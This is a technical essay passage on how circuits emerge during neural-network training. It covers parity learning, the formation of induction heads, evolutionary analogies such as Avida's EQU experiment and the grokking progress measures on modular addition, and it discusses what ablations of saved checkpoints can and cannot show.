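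Gradient descent doesn't build the general parity circuit at all, either step by step or all at once. The argument is therefore right that this circuit doesn't form gradually, but an example like this can't explain how a circuit that does exist formed. The post adds that a curriculum with richer training examples and a different loss could make parity learnable.

### Hidden progress

Gradient descent can succeed when the secret subset is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were secret. For every combination of architecture, distribution of starting weights and loss function in their main tests, at least one learning rate led to 100% accuracy in at least 5 of 25 runs. With most architectures, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

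One might think that the network stumbles about at random until it happens on the right bits. Barak and colleagues found several facts that don't fit this idea:

- In a million runs, none succeeded especially early. A learner that guesses subsets at random is most likely to succeed on its very first guess.
- Runs with the same starting weights took similar times, even when they saw different examples.
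- Making the network wider stopped helping beyond a certain size, whereas more parallel guesses should keep shortening a random search.

The simplest example of what happens instead has five bits, x₁ to x₅, of which the first two are secret, and the answer is y = x₁x₂. A single neuron adds up all five bits, each with weight 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loss decreases as the neuron's output agrees more with y, so the first update to the weight on bit i is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ, counting inputs that leave the neuron inactive as zero.

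For the first bit, y·x₁ is x₂, because x₁ times itself is 1. The neuron is active when most bits are +1, and in those cases x₂ is more often +1 than −1, so the average is 3/16. For the third bit, y·x₃ is x₁x₂x₃, and its average over the same inputs is −1/16. One exact update therefore raises the weights on the two secret bits by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three weights by 1/16 of it.

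The secret bits stand out after this one update, even though neither predicts the answer on its own. They can do so because the neuron responds to all the bits from the start, just as both weights in the two-weight network started slightly above zero. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the secret bits and the others a Fourier gap, and find that training gradually amplifies it. Computing parity takes several neurons of this type together.

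For this neuron, the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2) as n grows, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). With four secret bits, doubling the length of the string requires about eight times as many examples. If k grows along with n, the number soon becomes impossibly large. This is why the problem is learnable for small subsets but not in general, even though a wrong subset predicts nothing in both cases.

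The proof covers fewer cases than the experiments. For ordinary networks, it requires special starting weights and around nᵏ examples in each training step, enough for the secret bits to emerge in a single step. The experiments worked with as few as one example per step, a case Barak and colleagues leave as an open problem.

Barak and colleagues prove more about a simplified network that multiplies k sums together, each taken over a separate group of bits containing one secret bit. The weight on each secret bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the other secret bits. This network is the two-weight network with more factors, except that its loss has no term for the remaining error. For three or more factors, they prove that gradient flow spends almost all of the time before convergence with an error of at least 49%, and that this proportion approaches 100% as n grows,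 even though the weights on the secret bits increase throughout.

In ordinary networks, the distance of the weights from their starting values rose steadily during the loss plateau, in a way that distinguished real learning from training on noise. So a flat loss curve is weak evidence that no circuit is forming.

### From one algorithm to another

A circuit that grows from small weights does not have to replace an existing one. It is less clear whether gradient descent can gradually replace one working algorithm with another. Participants in an online forum argued about this for networks that move from a shallow solution to a general one.

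One of them doubted it, based on experience with hardware design. Nobody can turn a simple multiplier circuit into one that uses a faster algorithm by changing one wire at a time, because the designs in between don't multiply correctly. A finished memory chip gets worse if any single connection changes, even when changing a whole group would improve it. On this view, a network faces a barrier like the one that stops many small metal crystals from merging into a large one, even when the large crystal would have less energy.

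The other participant replied that a network with very many weights rarely gets stuck in training, since some change to the weights will usually lower the loss. A large network could contain both algorithms and output a weighted mixture, a times the first plus (1 − a) times the second, with a moving from 1 to 0. The sceptic answered that this is pruning, which explains how a network with both algorithms ends up with one, but not how it developed the second. The other participant conceded that two multiplication algorithms were unlikely to develop side by side.

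The comparison with hardware is weaker than it looks, because a wire is either connected or not, whereas a weight can be 0.01. If both algorithms are always right, then so is every mixture of them. The loss is therefore the same for every value of the mixing weight a, and doesn't push a in either direction. Some other pressure, such as weight decay, would have to favour the second algorithm for the mixture to shift towards it.

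The first algorithm also slows the growth of the second. Suppose the first supplies an amount A of the correct output, so that the two-weight network produces A + ab. The weight a then grows at the rate b(1 − A − ab). With A = 0.9, the second algorithm starts to grow at a tenth of its normal speed, and with A = 1 it does not grow at all. So gradual replacement is possible, but it depends on how much error the first algorithm leaves.

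### The induction circuit as three numbers

A transformer has far more than two weights, but the comparison is close for the induction circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer with two attention layers. Its input is a list of N items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. The model has to output that item's label. The items and labels are random vectors, so the model can find the label only in the context.

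The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of each vector. Muşat and colleagues proved that training from zero weights on the full data distribution moves them along only 19 directions, whatever the size of the model. This follows from symmetry, because rotating all the items and labels together produces equally likely data, so the average gradient cannot favour any particular direction among them. Only a few simple patterns in the weight matrices are then possible, and 19 numbers give their strengths.

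Three of these "pseudo-parameters" form the induction circuit:

- α makes each label attend to the item just before it, as a previous-token head does.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching mark, as an induction head does.
- γ passes the label found in this way to the output.

Only these three are large at the end of ordinary training. When Muşat and colleagues trained the model with only these three free to change, the circuit emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner. So in this setting, the other 16 are not needed for the circuit to form.

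For the version with three free parameters, they also proved the order in which the parameters emerge, counting a parameter as having emerged when it first exceeds 1/2. The order is always γ, then β, then α. The time for γ grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N². For long lists, doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly doubles the time for γ and quadruples the time for the whole circuit.

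All three start from exactly zero, where the two-weight network would be stuck. This circuit can still learn because an attention head with zero weights gives every position the same score and so returns the average of the context. This average contains a little of the correct label, and passing it to the output lowers the loss slightly, so γ can grow by itself. With ten pairs, a fully grown γ alone removes only 4 to 5% of the squared error, because the average consists mostly of wrong items and labels.

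Once γ has grown, better attention in the second layer improves the output, and β begins to rise. β can rise before α because even the untrained first layer copies a weak trace of each item to its label. The label's average covers only the tokens up to that point, which always include its own item. Because the trace is weak, β grows slowly. Once β and γ are both in place, sharper attention in the first layer improves the output considerably, and α rises quickly.

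All three therefore change continuously, but at very uneven speeds. They also emerge in the reverse of the order in which they act in the finished circuit, so the previous-token attention, which acts first, emerges last.

The parts also depend on one another differently during training. If γ were zero, the output would be zero whatever the attention layers did, so neither α nor β would receive any gradient. If β were zero, the second layer would ignore the marks, so α would receive no gradient. But β can start growing while α is still zero. In this model, β depends on γ to develop and α depends on β, but neither dependence holds in reverse. The proof assumes gradient flow, orthogonal input vectors and a query that always refers to the last pair, so it does not establish the order in which the parts develop in a language model.

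### Removing each direction

In July 2026, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, largely the same group, extended this approach in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They proved a similar result for a wide class of tasks, then trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences of four token pairs followed by a query. Only four of the model's 28 possible directions grew appreciably. Three are α, β and γ. The fourth, δ, lets the model predict a token's usual partner from memory, without using the context.

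They then ablated everything in the trained model except chosen directions. They measured in-context accuracy on tokens whose partners the model could not have memorised.

| Directions kept | In-context accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| α, β and γ | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| α and β | 0.00 | 4.38 |
| α and γ | 0.05 | 3.99 |
| β and γ | 0.03 | 7.47 |

With all three directions, the model does almost as well as before, and with any one of them missing, it almost always fails. This is very clear evidence that the trained model needs all three, although it comes from a single run of 250 training steps. In the closely related model of 2025, the directions emerge one after another, so the trained model's need for all three does not imply that they had to appear together.

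The losses show why these ablated networks are a poor guide to earlier stages. With γ missing, the loss is 4.38, exactly what the model would get by giving each of the 80 possible tokens the same probability (ln 80). With α missing, the loss is 7.47, much worse than uniform guessing. The second layer probably still matches marks with its full trained strength, but the first layer no longer writes those marks correctly, so the model assigns high probability to wrong tokens. Gradient descent is unlikely to have led the model through such a state. When β emerges before α in training, β is still weak and the output has adjusted to that.

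The model scores 0.22 on a test of memorised pairs when intact, but 0.99 when everything except the direction δ is ablated.

During training, δ grew first and levelled off before the other three had changed much. Musat and colleagues prove that δ then slows the others, much as the existing solution A slows a and b. The gradient on the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction of its normal size, roughly equal to the share of queries that memory gets wrong. If half of all queries involve rare tokens, and a tenth of the others have an unusual partner in the context, that share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the circuit grows at about 55% of its normal rate. Repeating the relevant pair in the context increases the gradient, in proportion to the number of repeats when the context is long.

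The starting weights can determine which circuit forms. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can build an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the initial strength of two of the attention patterns and recorded which circuit formed. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a strong start for both its own matching pattern and a pattern that belongs only to the circuit in layers 2 and 3. They tentatively suggest that the second pattern strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then inhibits the one in layers 1 and 3. If they are right, the outcome depended on a pattern outside the circuit that formed, and ablating that circuit's parts would not reveal this.

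## The same inference in evolutionary biology

Biologists have argued for a century about whether a system can arise step by step if it needs every one of its parts. Saphra drew on evolutionary biology when she warned against explaining a model from its final state alone. The debate also led to an experiment that recorded the full ancestry of a complex function. Almost nobody has such a record for a circuit in a language model.

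### Useful first, essential later

The geneticist Hermann Muller argued that a long, gradual history produces indispensable parts in a 1918 paper on lethal genetic factors, *Genetic Variability, Twin Hybrids and Constant Hybrids*. In a passage quoted by TalkOrigins, a website that answers creationist arguments, he says that many characters of an organism were "merely an asset" when new, but became necessary after other necessary characters changed in ways that relied on them. He therefore expected a great many mutations, perhaps most, to be lethal.

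Muller returned to the idea in 1939 to explain why evolution rarely runs backwards. A new mutation lasts only if it works with the genes already present. Some will depend on an earlier novelty, which then becomes hard to remove. He added that the novelty may have become established "with or without the aid of selection", so it need not have been useful even at first.

The biochemist Michael Behe drew the opposite conclusion in his 1996 book *Darwin's Black Box*. He called a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when any one of them is removed. His examples included a mousetrap, blood clotting, and the flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria use to swim. He argued that evolution could not produce such a system directly, meaning by continuously improving one function that always works by the same mechanism, because a precursor that lacks a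 part "is by definition nonfunctional". He inferred that an intelligent designer was responsible, a conclusion that the scientific community rejects.

The argument assumes that evolution only ever adds parts. TalkOrigins illustrates the mistake with a bridge made of three stones standing side by side. Someone lays a long flat stone across the top, and later the middle stone disappears. People could cross the bridge at every stage, but it now needs all three remaining stones, because the flat stone became essential once the middle one was gone.

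The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr, in *Darwin v. Intelligent Design (Again)*, his review of Behe's book, credits Muller with a version that works by improvement. Part A does a job, perhaps badly. Part B is added and improves how A works, but A still works without it. Then A changes in a way that relies on B, and B becomes indispensable. Orr considers gene duplication an especially important case, because the organism lived without the second copy before the duplication. He also compares evolution to programming. A programmer may improve a program one line at a time, keeping it working throughout, and end up with a version that needs every line. It may be impossible to tell from the final version the order in which the lines were added, because revision tends to erase the clues. Weight decay erases the clues in the two-weight network in much the same way.

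In a later review, which the blog post *evo part 2* (2004) reproduces, Orr distinguishes this route from "scaffolding", in which useless supports fall away and leave a core that needs all its parts. The stone bridge is an example of scaffolding.

Behe (2001), in *Reply to My Critics*, granted that A and B could evolve as Orr describes if a single protein can do the job weakly on its own. But he argued that some mechanisms need several parts from the start. A flagellum must have a paddle, a rotor and a motor, and none of these alone would allow even poor swimming. He proposed limiting his definition to systems that *necessarily* have several parts.

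The induction circuit arguably meets this stricter definition, since a single attention layer cannot do what the circuit does. But under this definition, each part is either present or absent, whereas in the simplified transformer of Muşat and colleagues, the circuit's first step already happens weakly before training.

Behe also conceded a more general weakness in his definition. It describes removing a part from a working system, whereas evolution has to bring parts together to make a new system. He called this an asymmetry and hoped to repair it in later work. The same asymmetry arises when researchers use ablation to explain how a circuit formed.

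### Digital organisms with a complete ancestry

Extinction and gaps in the fossil record make it hard to trace the origin of complex features in living things. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, avoided this problem by studying digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The software, Avida, kept a record that let them trace every ancestor.

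A digital organism's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 let it copy itself efficiently and 35 did nothing. Each population started with 3,600 identical copies of this ancestor and ran for the equivalent of 15,873 ancestral generations. An organism ran faster, and so reproduced faster, if it could perform any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The two easiest functions each doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32.

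To perform EQU, an organism takes two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. This requires at least five uses of *nand*, the only logic operation among the 26 instructions, and other instructions to coordinate them. The organism received no reward if even one bit of its output was wrong.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, and Lenski and colleagues examined one of these 23 in detail. They counted a step whenever an organism on the line of descent differed genetically from its parent, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of these 111 steps, 45 increased fitness (the expected rate of reproduction), 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful.

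They then ran what an interpretability researcher would call single-component ablations. In the first organism that could perform EQU, they replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing. Replacing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU, yet a single mutation had produced the function. Eight of the 35 came from the original ancestor, and of the 27 that had evolved since, 26 were in place before any organism in the lineage performed EQU. Twenty-two of the 35 were also needed for simpler functions.

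So the function appeared suddenly, although its parts had accumulated over more than a hundred steps. The knockout scan does not show either fact. It would have identified the same 35 instructions if they had all arrived at once.

Across the 23 populations, the scans found between 17 and 43 necessary instructions, with a median of 28. The count of 17 seemed too low, because the shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. The genome with the count of 17 turned out to be partly redundant, so removing one instruction at a time missed some of the instructions it used. Singh and colleagues had the same problem when they removed single attention heads.

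#### A harmful step

At step 110, immediately before EQU appeared, a mutation destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the two easiest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genotype. To test whether the mutation contributed to EQU or was simply a harmful change outweighed by the next mutation, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU. The organism could then no longer perform EQU, so the function depended on the earlier mutation in that genome.

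The same test revealed similar cases in the other populations. In five of the 23, including this one, the mutation just before EQU was harmful when it arose, and in three of those five, reversing it eliminated EQU.

These reversals are strong evidence that the harmful mutations contributed to the first working versions. They don't show that those populations could never have evolved EQU by another route, since each reversal tests one genome at one moment. The final organism also doesn't show that its ancestors lost NAND just before they gained EQU, because the lineage performed all nine functions, including NAND, from step 306 onwards.

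#### Removing the rewards

To learn what EQU needed in order to evolve, Lenski and colleagues changed the conditions and ran evolution again.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The middle row combines ten populations from each of 36 environments, one environment for each way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance (P = 0.08). EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no particular simpler function, or pair of them, was essential. The original populations also support this conclusion, because each simpler function was missing from at least one of the 23 immediate parents of the first EQU performers.

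When only EQU was rewarded, it evolved in none of the 50 populations, even though they tested more genotypes (about 21.5 million on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded). The true rate may not be zero, since a 6% chance per population would still give no successes about one time in 20, but it is clearly well below the 46% seen when all nine functions were rewarded. In this system, EQU depended on rewards for *some* simpler functions but not on any particular one. A knockout scan cannot find this kind of dependence because no single part corresponds to it.

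Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had favored the outcome by choosing a function that can build on simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. The reply holds in principle, because the experiment shows that a system with dozens of indispensable parts can evolve step by step. Establishing whether a particular biological system had useful intermediate stages requires separate evidence.

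### A proton pump that lost its way into complexity

In EQU, parts became necessary as a new function arose. *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (Finnigan and colleagues, 2012) describes a case in which parts became necessary while the function seems to have stayed the same. The machine is a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells, and part of it is a ring of proteins. In fungi the ring contains three kinds of protein, Vma3, Vma11 and Vma16, and yeast needs all three. An older version had only two kinds, because a single ancestral protein did the work that Vma3 and Vma11 now share.

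The gene for that ancestral protein was duplicated roughly 800 million years ago. The two resulting proteins then each lost some of the surfaces that had attached the ancestral protein to its neighbours in the ring, but they lost different ones. Suppose a complete ring needs attachments of types x and y, and the ancestral protein could make both. If one of its descendants can now make only x and the other only y, a complete ring needs both proteins.

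Finnigan and colleagues tested this history by inferring the ancestral protein's sequence from its modern descendants and putting a gene for it into yeast. National Geographic's *Resurrecting Evolution to Solve an 800-Million-Year-Old Puzzle* reports that yeast normally stops growing when both modern genes are shut down, but did well with the ancestral protein in their place. It also reports an estimated 25 changes to the protein's building blocks on the way to Vma3 and 31 on the way to Vma11. Yet introducing just one historical mutation from each lineage into the ancestral protein was enough to make both versions necessary, though this doesn't show that these two mutations were the first to have that effect.

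Deleting Vma11 from modern yeast would show that the ring needs it. It would not show that Vma11 brought a new ability, and the experiments found no sign of one. Ford Doolittle (2012), in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, points out that nobody can prove the change brought no subtle advantage, but considers neutrality the best default assumption. This kind of change may also evolve fairly easily, since *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identifies at least eight other duplications that resemble this one.

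Not every protein complex has this kind of history. Vertebrate haemoglobin has four subunits. According to *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, the step from one subunit to two may have been neutral, but the step from two to four immediately brought useful new properties. Knockouts of the modern proteins could not have distinguished these histories. The review calls reconstructing ancestral or intermediate forms the "gold standard" for testing such accounts.

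### How far the comparison goes

In neural networks too, dependence can develop over time, as it does in the two-weight network, and supports can disappear, as the direct route to the output did in the network of Singh and colleagues. These lessons do not depend on how the changes come about, so they hold for both mutation and gradient descent.

Mutation and gradient descent also differ in other ways that affect what a researcher can infer. A mutation in Avida usually changes only one instruction, so it makes sense to ask which of the 35 instructions came first. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at every step. When two heads both strengthen gradually, their order may depend on how strong a head must be to count as present. The order that Muşat and colleagues proved relies on such a threshold.

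A training run also has no population. The mutation that more than halved fitness affected two organisms and left the others unharmed. A network has only one set of weights, so the whole run would have to pass through the damaged state. Gradient descent with very small steps never raises the loss it is minimizing, so it could not make a change like that mutation. Real training uses larger steps and a random sample of the data each time, so the loss can rise for a while, but the gradient still doesn't produce harmful changes at random the way mutation does.

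Progress can be invisible in both systems, for different reasons. An organism with most of EQU in place received no reward for it, and the parts accumulated largely because they helped with other functions. In the two-weight network, the weights grow during the plateau because they make a tiny contribution to the final function. So the fact that EQU never evolved without rewards for other functions does not imply that a neural circuit needs a simpler, useful circuit to build on.

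The history of the proton pump is harder to apply to neural networks, because it depends on mutations that selection doesn't remove. Suppose two heads supply the same information with strengths u and v, and later layers use only the sum u + v. Every training example then pushes u and v equally, so plain gradient descent leaves the difference between them unchanged, and weight decay shrinks it. If the heads share two jobs in this way, neither will drift into doing only one of them. This is a very simple case, and in real heads, where strength is a product of several weights, an initial difference can widen. But a researcher who finds two specialised heads, each indispensable, can't assume they came from an interchangeable pair just because proteins sometimes do.

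Researchers who study networks have one advantage over those who study proteins. Finnigan and colleagues had to infer their ancestral protein from its descendants, whereas a saved checkpoint is an actual ancestor of the finished model, and anyone who has it can run and ablate it.

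## Ablating saved checkpoints

An experimenter with a series of checkpoints can ablate the same component or subspace in each one and plot the effect against training time. Singh and colleagues did this for the first-layer heads' direct route to the output and found that it mattered only early in training. When they cut the second-layer heads' route to the output instead, the damage grew during training, especially after the phase change.

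### What the curve dates

Each point on such a curve shows how much the model needs the part at that checkpoint, so the curve dates the period in which the model comes to depend on the part. The part may have begun to form much earlier. In the two-weight network, both weights grow throughout the plateau, while zeroing either still does little harm. In the more extreme run that starts from a = 1 and b = 0, zeroing a does no harm at first, although a is already large, because b is still zero and the output doesn't yet depend on a. The curve for a would in effect date the growth of b.

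A rising curve also does not show that the part drove later changes. A curve near zero is ambiguous because a direction that carries some information in the final model may not have carried it earlier, so a harmless early ablation may only mean that the information was somewhere else. The replacement value also matters because a component's average output changes during training. Using the final average at every checkpoint mixes the model's real dependence on the component with damage from an unsuitable value.

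Repeating an ablation on other checkpoints can also overturn a conclusion drawn from the final one. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) scores how lively a model's behaviour is when it repeatedly receives its own output as input. Ablating an early attention block lowered the final checkpoint's score from 0.98 to 0.18, and also ablating any one of five other layers raised it again. Measurements on five checkpoints showed that the further ablation moved the score part of the way towards some middle value, raising low scores and lowering high ones. The final checkpoint's score rose because it was already low after the first ablation, not because removing more of a network makes it livelier.

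Researchers call a quantity tracked across checkpoints in this way a progress measure. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the term to the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues. A progress measure doesn't have to involve ablation. Singh and colleagues, for example, also tracked how much more each head attended to the correct label than to the wrong one. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically work out the finished mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.

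### Addition on a circle

The most complete example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), who trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. The model receives two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and has to output their sum c on this clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

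Such networks show what researchers call grokking. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reaches 100%, but accuracy on the test pairs stays low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when it climbs to nearly 100%. Someone who watched only the accuracy might think the network memorised the training pairs, stopped learning for thousands of epochs and then suddenly learned to add.

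Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, at the angle wa for the number a, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. The attention and MLP layers then combine the sines and cosines of the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

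Finally, the output layer gives each candidate answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score is highest when c is the correct sum, because the angle is then a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1.

One frequency is not enough in practice. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores clearly separates it from the correct answer. The network in the main experiment adds up five such waves, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

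To check this account, they ablated frequencies instead of heads or neurons. They wrote the network's scores over all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves in a and b, then set chosen waves to zero. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the waves of the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions through which the MLP layer passes those frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

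### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures, which they computed at checkpoints throughout training:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, along with a constant term. It measures what the addition circuit can do by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are missing. It measures how well the model does without the circuit. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them should do little harm to a model that relies on memory.

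On this basis they divided the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Continues to fall | Falls suddenly |

At the end of the memorisation phase, the model does well on the training pairs with or without the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the training loss stays flat, but removing those frequencies harms performance more and more, because the model comes to produce the same answers by a different method.

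The circuit therefore developed well before test accuracy rose. In that period, ablating everything except the key frequencies improves the model's performance, because the memorised solution interferes with the circuit on new pairs. The sudden rise in test accuracy happens mainly in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes the memorised solution.

At epoch 1,400, the part of the network outside the key frequencies was producing the correct answers on the training pairs. Ablating that part of the finished network slightly improves its performance, so someone with only the final checkpoint might conclude that it had never been useful. No ablation of that checkpoint could reveal the earlier solution, because weight decay had already removed it.

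Four more runs with other random seeds went through the same phases. All five finished memorising at around 1,400 epochs, but the later phases came at different times. The runs also settled on different key frequencies (one used 2, 9, 19 and 31), so a researcher can't compute these two measures until a run is over and its key frequencies are known. Nanda and colleagues mention that one can instead compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and take the highest, and they report broadly similar curves. They still had no way to predict when a network would start to generalise.

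Because the frequencies are chosen after training, the measures track only those that were still present at the end. If another frequency grew for a while and then disappeared, the measures would count its contribution as part of the remainder, together with the memorised answers.

The progress measures don't establish what drove the transition either. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, which suggested that weight decay was responsible, but the stronger evidence came from changing the training. Without weight decay or similar regularisation, the network memorised the training data and never generalised, and its excluded loss never rose. Dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, could replace weight decay in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

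### Later work on grokking

The finding that the circuit grows early doesn't depend on this particular analysis. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, found the same pattern on a related task, a² + b, also modulo 113. Their method doesn't require the researcher to work out the whole algorithm. It freezes the model and searches one of its blocks for a small set of neurons whose outputs cluster according to a hypothesised variable, here a². A simple classifier then tests whether the clusters identify the value of a² on new inputs. The classifier's accuracy passed 90% before epoch 10,000, whereas the model's own test accuracy began to rise rapidly only around then and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500.

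Later explanations keep the idea of two competing solutions but make it more precise. Barez and colleagues highlight a 2023 account by Varma and colleagues, in which the memorising and generalising circuits differ in efficiency under weight decay. The account predicted two new effects, which experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has learned to generalise loses that ability. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement stops short of full accuracy.

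*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) isolates the period after memorisation by simulating a network that can change only in ways that keep the training loss at exactly zero while its weights shrink. The simulated network still starts to generalise after about 1,000 steps and arranges the numbers on circles. In this approximation, the training loss doesn't favour any of the allowed changes over others, and the pressure towards smaller weights is enough to build the circuit.

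In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) revise the phases of grokking. They studied two-layer networks without attention, in which each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. They prove for gradient flow that these frequencies compete within the neuron. The winning frequency starts out strong, with its input and output waves already well aligned. They describe grokking as memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay prunes the remaining noise and refines the winning frequencies.

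On their account, a disturbed version of this competition is already under way while the network memorises. If the same is true of the transformer, its addition circuit began to form before epoch 1,400, while the model didn't yet depend on it. The excluded loss would be consistent with this, because it measures only dependence. But "circuit formation" would then be a poor name for a phase that starts when the model begins to depend on the circuit.

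*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) separates two questions that this literature often conflates. The "reverse" question is which circuit a trained network uses, and the "forward" question is why training produced that circuit. A network can add using waves, but that doesn't mean gradient descent must find this solution. The paper addresses the forward question by working out which statistics of the training data dominate the gradient and which frequencies they favour.

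### Causal at each checkpoint, correlational over time

Singh and colleagues object that progress measures show less than they seem to. Ablating a checkpoint is an intervention that shows what the model depends on at that point in training, but it doesn't intervene in the learning between checkpoints. The quantity that the measure tracks may have influenced the rest of training, or it may just have changed at the same time.

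The two-weight network shows how this can mislead. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a develops without the partly trained b obscuring the result. At each checkpoint, the researcher sets b to its final value of 1 and records the loss, which is then (1 − a)²/2. The last column of the table shows a different experiment, in which b is 1 from the start of training and only a has to be learned.

| Time t | Loss of the ordinary run | Loss with b set to 1 at this checkpoint | Loss with b fixed at 1 throughout training |
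|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4999 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.473 | 0.066 |
| 2.3 | 0.490 | 0.406 | 0.005 |
| 4.6 | 0.125 | 0.043 | 0.00005 |

The progress measure in the third column falls slowly at first and then quickly, so a seems to go through a phase change of its own. In the last column, the loss falls exponentially from the start, because a weak b doesn't slow a's learning. Setting b to 1 at a checkpoint corrects b for the test, but a was still trained alongside a weak b up to that point.

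Singh and colleagues found this in a similar model with three interacting lists of numbers, and then in their transformer. At each checkpoint they gave the induction head a perfect attention pattern, so that the loss depended only on how well the network copied the label to the output. The resulting loss curve had a phase change. But when they supplied the perfect pattern throughout training, the network learned to copy along a smooth exponential curve. The progress measure correctly showed that copying developed sooner than the rest of the circuit, but not that copying is simple to learn by itself while the other parts slow one another's learning.

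The objection is right about causes, but the measure is still accurate about the actual history. In the ordinary run, a grew slowly and then quickly. This doesn't show that a has to grow this way, or that its growth set off the fall in the loss.

The same limit applies to grokking. The restricted loss fell before the test loss, which shows the order of events. Nanda and colleagues also argue that the finished circuit made the cleanup possible, since weight decay could shrink the memorised solution once the network could get the same answers with smaller weights. This is plausible, because losing the memorised answers without a replacement would have raised the training loss. But the argument relies on reasoning about how training works, and the curves alone don't prove it.

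Singh and colleagues also describe the advantages of progress measures. These measures need only saved checkpoints and forward passes, so researchers can test many ideas quickly. They also work when the training data are secret, as is often the case even for open language models. An experiment that intervenes throughout training needs the data and about three times as much compute per step, though it can still use less compute in total if the altered network learns quickly enough.

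### Ablations that would break anything

The ablation itself can also produce misleading results. As a control in their experiment on a² + b, Lepori and colleagues searched the network for a circuit that computes b², which the task doesn't require. The set of neurons they found identified b² with only 54.9% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Yet ablating this set destroyed the model's performance, just as ablating the circuit for a² did.

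They don't consider this a problem for their method, because the classifier had already shown that these neurons didn't compute b², and nobody can predict what removing such a set will do. But a researcher with only the ablation result would have concluded that the model needs b².

They also erased everything that a linear probe could use to read a², and repeated this across training. Test accuracy dropped to nearly zero at every stage, even though the circuit for a² developed gradually. A probe can read a² from the identity of a itself, so the erasure has to destroy the input. The resulting curve therefore measures how much the model depends on a, which it does throughout training, and would wrongly date the model's use of a² to the very beginning.

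Ablating other components for comparison at every checkpoint helps to catch such errors. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, Lepori and colleagues ablated random sets of neurons from outside a circuit, each the same size as the circuit, and found that this did no harm. Li and Subramani's results suggest that this test is too easy to pass on its own, since ablating circuits for unrelated tasks also does more damage than ablating random components. Ablating the circuit for another task would be a stricter comparison, though the experimenter would have to find that circuit first.

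### Gaps between checkpoints

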